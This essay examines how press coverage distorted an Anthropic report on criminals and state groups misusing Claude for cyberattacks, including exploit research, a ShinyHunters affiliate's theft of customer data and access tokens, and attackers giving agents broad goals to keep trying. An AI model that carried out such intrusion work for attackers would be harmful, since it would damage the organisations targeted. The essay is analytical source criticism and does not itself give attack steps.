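Press coverage changed Anthropic's account most when describing GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that searched for unknown software flaws. CyberScoop wrote early in its article that two undergraduates "ran" the exploit foundry, but later described undergraduates as only partly responsible for the group's work. The Next Web attributed the whole operation, which had roughly fifty targets, to two students.

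Anthropic said the students were two of the operators in a group that ran five lines of work in parallel. Both articles also left out the students' relevant training, including one student's internship at a security company. Anthropic's account supports a much weaker conclusion about how far AI lowers the skill barrier than the articles do. A reader of either article could conclude that AI had let two ordinary students match a professional research team.

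Martin and Riley both correctly described the students as two members of a larger group. Riley made a different mistake, writing that the group ran its exploit foundries "against about 50 organizations". Those 50 were the targets of the whole operation, and Anthropic did not report that the group had broken into any of them with a foundry exploit. The error makes the AI-assisted research look more successful than Anthropic showed it to be.

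CyberScoop and The Next Web also described the Russian espionage group as one person. CyberScoop attributed the group's campaign to an actor using the name JackPoterz, and The Next Web attributed it to "a Russian-speaking operator". In Anthropic's report, JackPoterz is one of several operators. Anthropic probably contributed to the confusion by calling both individuals and groups "the actor". The mistake mainly affects the resources the campaign seems to have required. If one person had hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, stolen drone designs and broken into a North African government agency, AI would have replaced a great many people. But the group apparently belongs to an intelligence service, and nobody outside it knows how many staff took part.

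Shao's article makes the most changes to Anthropic's wording that bear directly on skill. Shao wrote that attackers had used Claude to find their way around corporate systems they "barely understood". Anthropic wrote, more cautiously, that very often the operator "may not directly understand each target environment". Shao's version presents this possibility as fact and suggests general ignorance, whereas Anthropic mentioned only the particular target.

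The word "trivial" was similarly applied to more than Anthropic had claimed. Anthropic wrote that AI makes different target environments "trivial to understand and adjust to", while Shao wrote that AI is making cyberattacks "almost trivially easy". Understanding a network is only one part of an attack, because the attacker still has to get in, avoid detection and profit from the data.

Shao also moved the claim that AI agents did nearly all the work to an earlier point in the attack. Anthropic's paragraph describes how a ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from a session store. The sentence about the agents comes right after the token theft. Riley applied it to that theft, and CyberScoop quoted it in the same place. Shao applied it to the theft of the 200 customers'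 data and mentioned the tokens in a later paragraph.

Anthropic's sentence might cover the entire intrusion, so Shao's reading could be right. But the choice of reading affects how much skill AI seems to have supplied. Copying tokens from a single store takes little expertise once an attacker can read it. Finding a way from the provider's systems to 200 customers' data probably takes more. Shao credits the agents with the harder task without mentioning that Anthropic's wording is ambiguous.

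The same article also makes it look as though Anthropic had reported how the affiliate instructed Claude. After describing the token theft, Shao wrote that the hackers gave Claude broad objectives and told it to keep trying until something worked. Anthropic described this "vibe hacking" as a pattern that intrusions often resemble, but did not say that this affiliate had worked that way. The affiliate's instructions to the agents would be some of the best available evidence of the affiliate's skill.

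Headlines can also credit Claude with another program's work. The figure in the headline of Paganini (2026), *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*, a Security Affairs article, comes from the ShinyHunters case. In Anthropic's account, a single operator, frkoo, searched those apps with a ready-made scanning tool, and Anthropic did not specify what Claude contributed. Paganini's summary that AI is lowering the cost of attacks is better supported than the headline.

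### Who assessed the claim independently?

Press coverage provided little independent confirmation of the report. CyberScoop, Fortune, Reuters and Axios quoted no outside expert on whether attackers now need less skill. The Next Web quoted Klein, who works for Anthropic. The AP interviewed an outsider, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, but he addressed a different issue, objecting that companies such as Anthropic have to make value judgments for all of society without democratic oversight.

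Martin reported applause from security experts, but that does not settle the question either. In the article, Martin praised the detailed analysis and the technical indicators, and an expert can welcome both without accepting the claim about skill.

The one expert Martin named, David Agranovich of Google, supported the claim. Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council, compared AI to the commercial spyware industry in a social media post. He wrote that both lower the barrier to entry and give state-grade capabilities to actors who could never have built them.

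The comparison is useful because it separates having a capability from being able to create it. A government that buys spyware can break into phones even if nobody on its staff could write the software. Experts are still necessary, but the seller employs them. AI agents may similarly give hacking capabilities to someone who cannot write an exploit.

However, spyware companies sell a finished product, mostly to governments that already have investigators and a list of targets, whereas the operator of an AI agent often has to direct it and check what it finds. Spyware is also expensive, so the industry mainly shows that customers with money can get around a lack of skill. Agranovich's experience makes this judgement worth taking seriously, but the published summary of his post contains no evidence beyond Anthropic's own cases.

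Martin also quoted a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance said advanced AI would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. It issued the warning in June, before Anthropic's report, and Martin quoted nothing from it about whether beginners or experts would gain more.

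The security expert Bruce Schneier posted about the report on his blog two weeks after it came out, but *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (Schneier, 2026) gave no opinion on the claim. The post mostly reproduces highlights from *Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings* (Magnus, 2026), a list of one-sentence findings with links to the passages they summarise. The list appeared on Daniel Miessler's website, which labels it "AI Created, Human Basic Idea". It may help readers navigate a long document, but it adds no evidence, and it is not an independent assessment just because Schneier shared it.

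According to the passages Schneier highlighted, attackers used AI to "industrialize" credential theft and other work, while people selected targets and reviewed important results. The passages do not describe the attackers as unskilled, so they fit the claim about labour better than the claim about skill.

In his introduction, Schneier wrongly describes the report as covering "all of the Claude misuses" that Anthropic detected, when the company had published only selected examples. A reader who believed the list was complete would think that most known attackers who use Claude are as capable as the hacktivist or the Russian group. In the comments, blog reader Clive Robinson rejected that idea of completeness, and asked what Anthropic had failed to detect and how it had decided which detected cases to act on.

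In a personal newsletter, Maier (2026, *AI in the Crosshairs*) noted the limits of what anyone can learn from a company's "self-generated" threat intelligence, but still wrote that the line between a "lone hobbyist" and a state espionage unit was beginning to blur. Anthropic did not describe any of the attackers in its cyber cases as a hobbyist, and several showed clear signs of training or criminal experience.

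These articles were friendlier to Anthropic than the reception in November 2025, when security researchers openly criticized its account of the Chinese campaign. The Stack reported one complaint at the time, that Anthropic had mentioned open-source hacking tools without naming any. The September report names several, including PentAGI and the scanner that frkoo used, and lists technical indicators for most of its cyber cases. These additions answer some of the earlier criticism about secrecy. However, they do not show how much the attackers could have done without AI, so the warmer reception is weak evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for sophisticated attacks.
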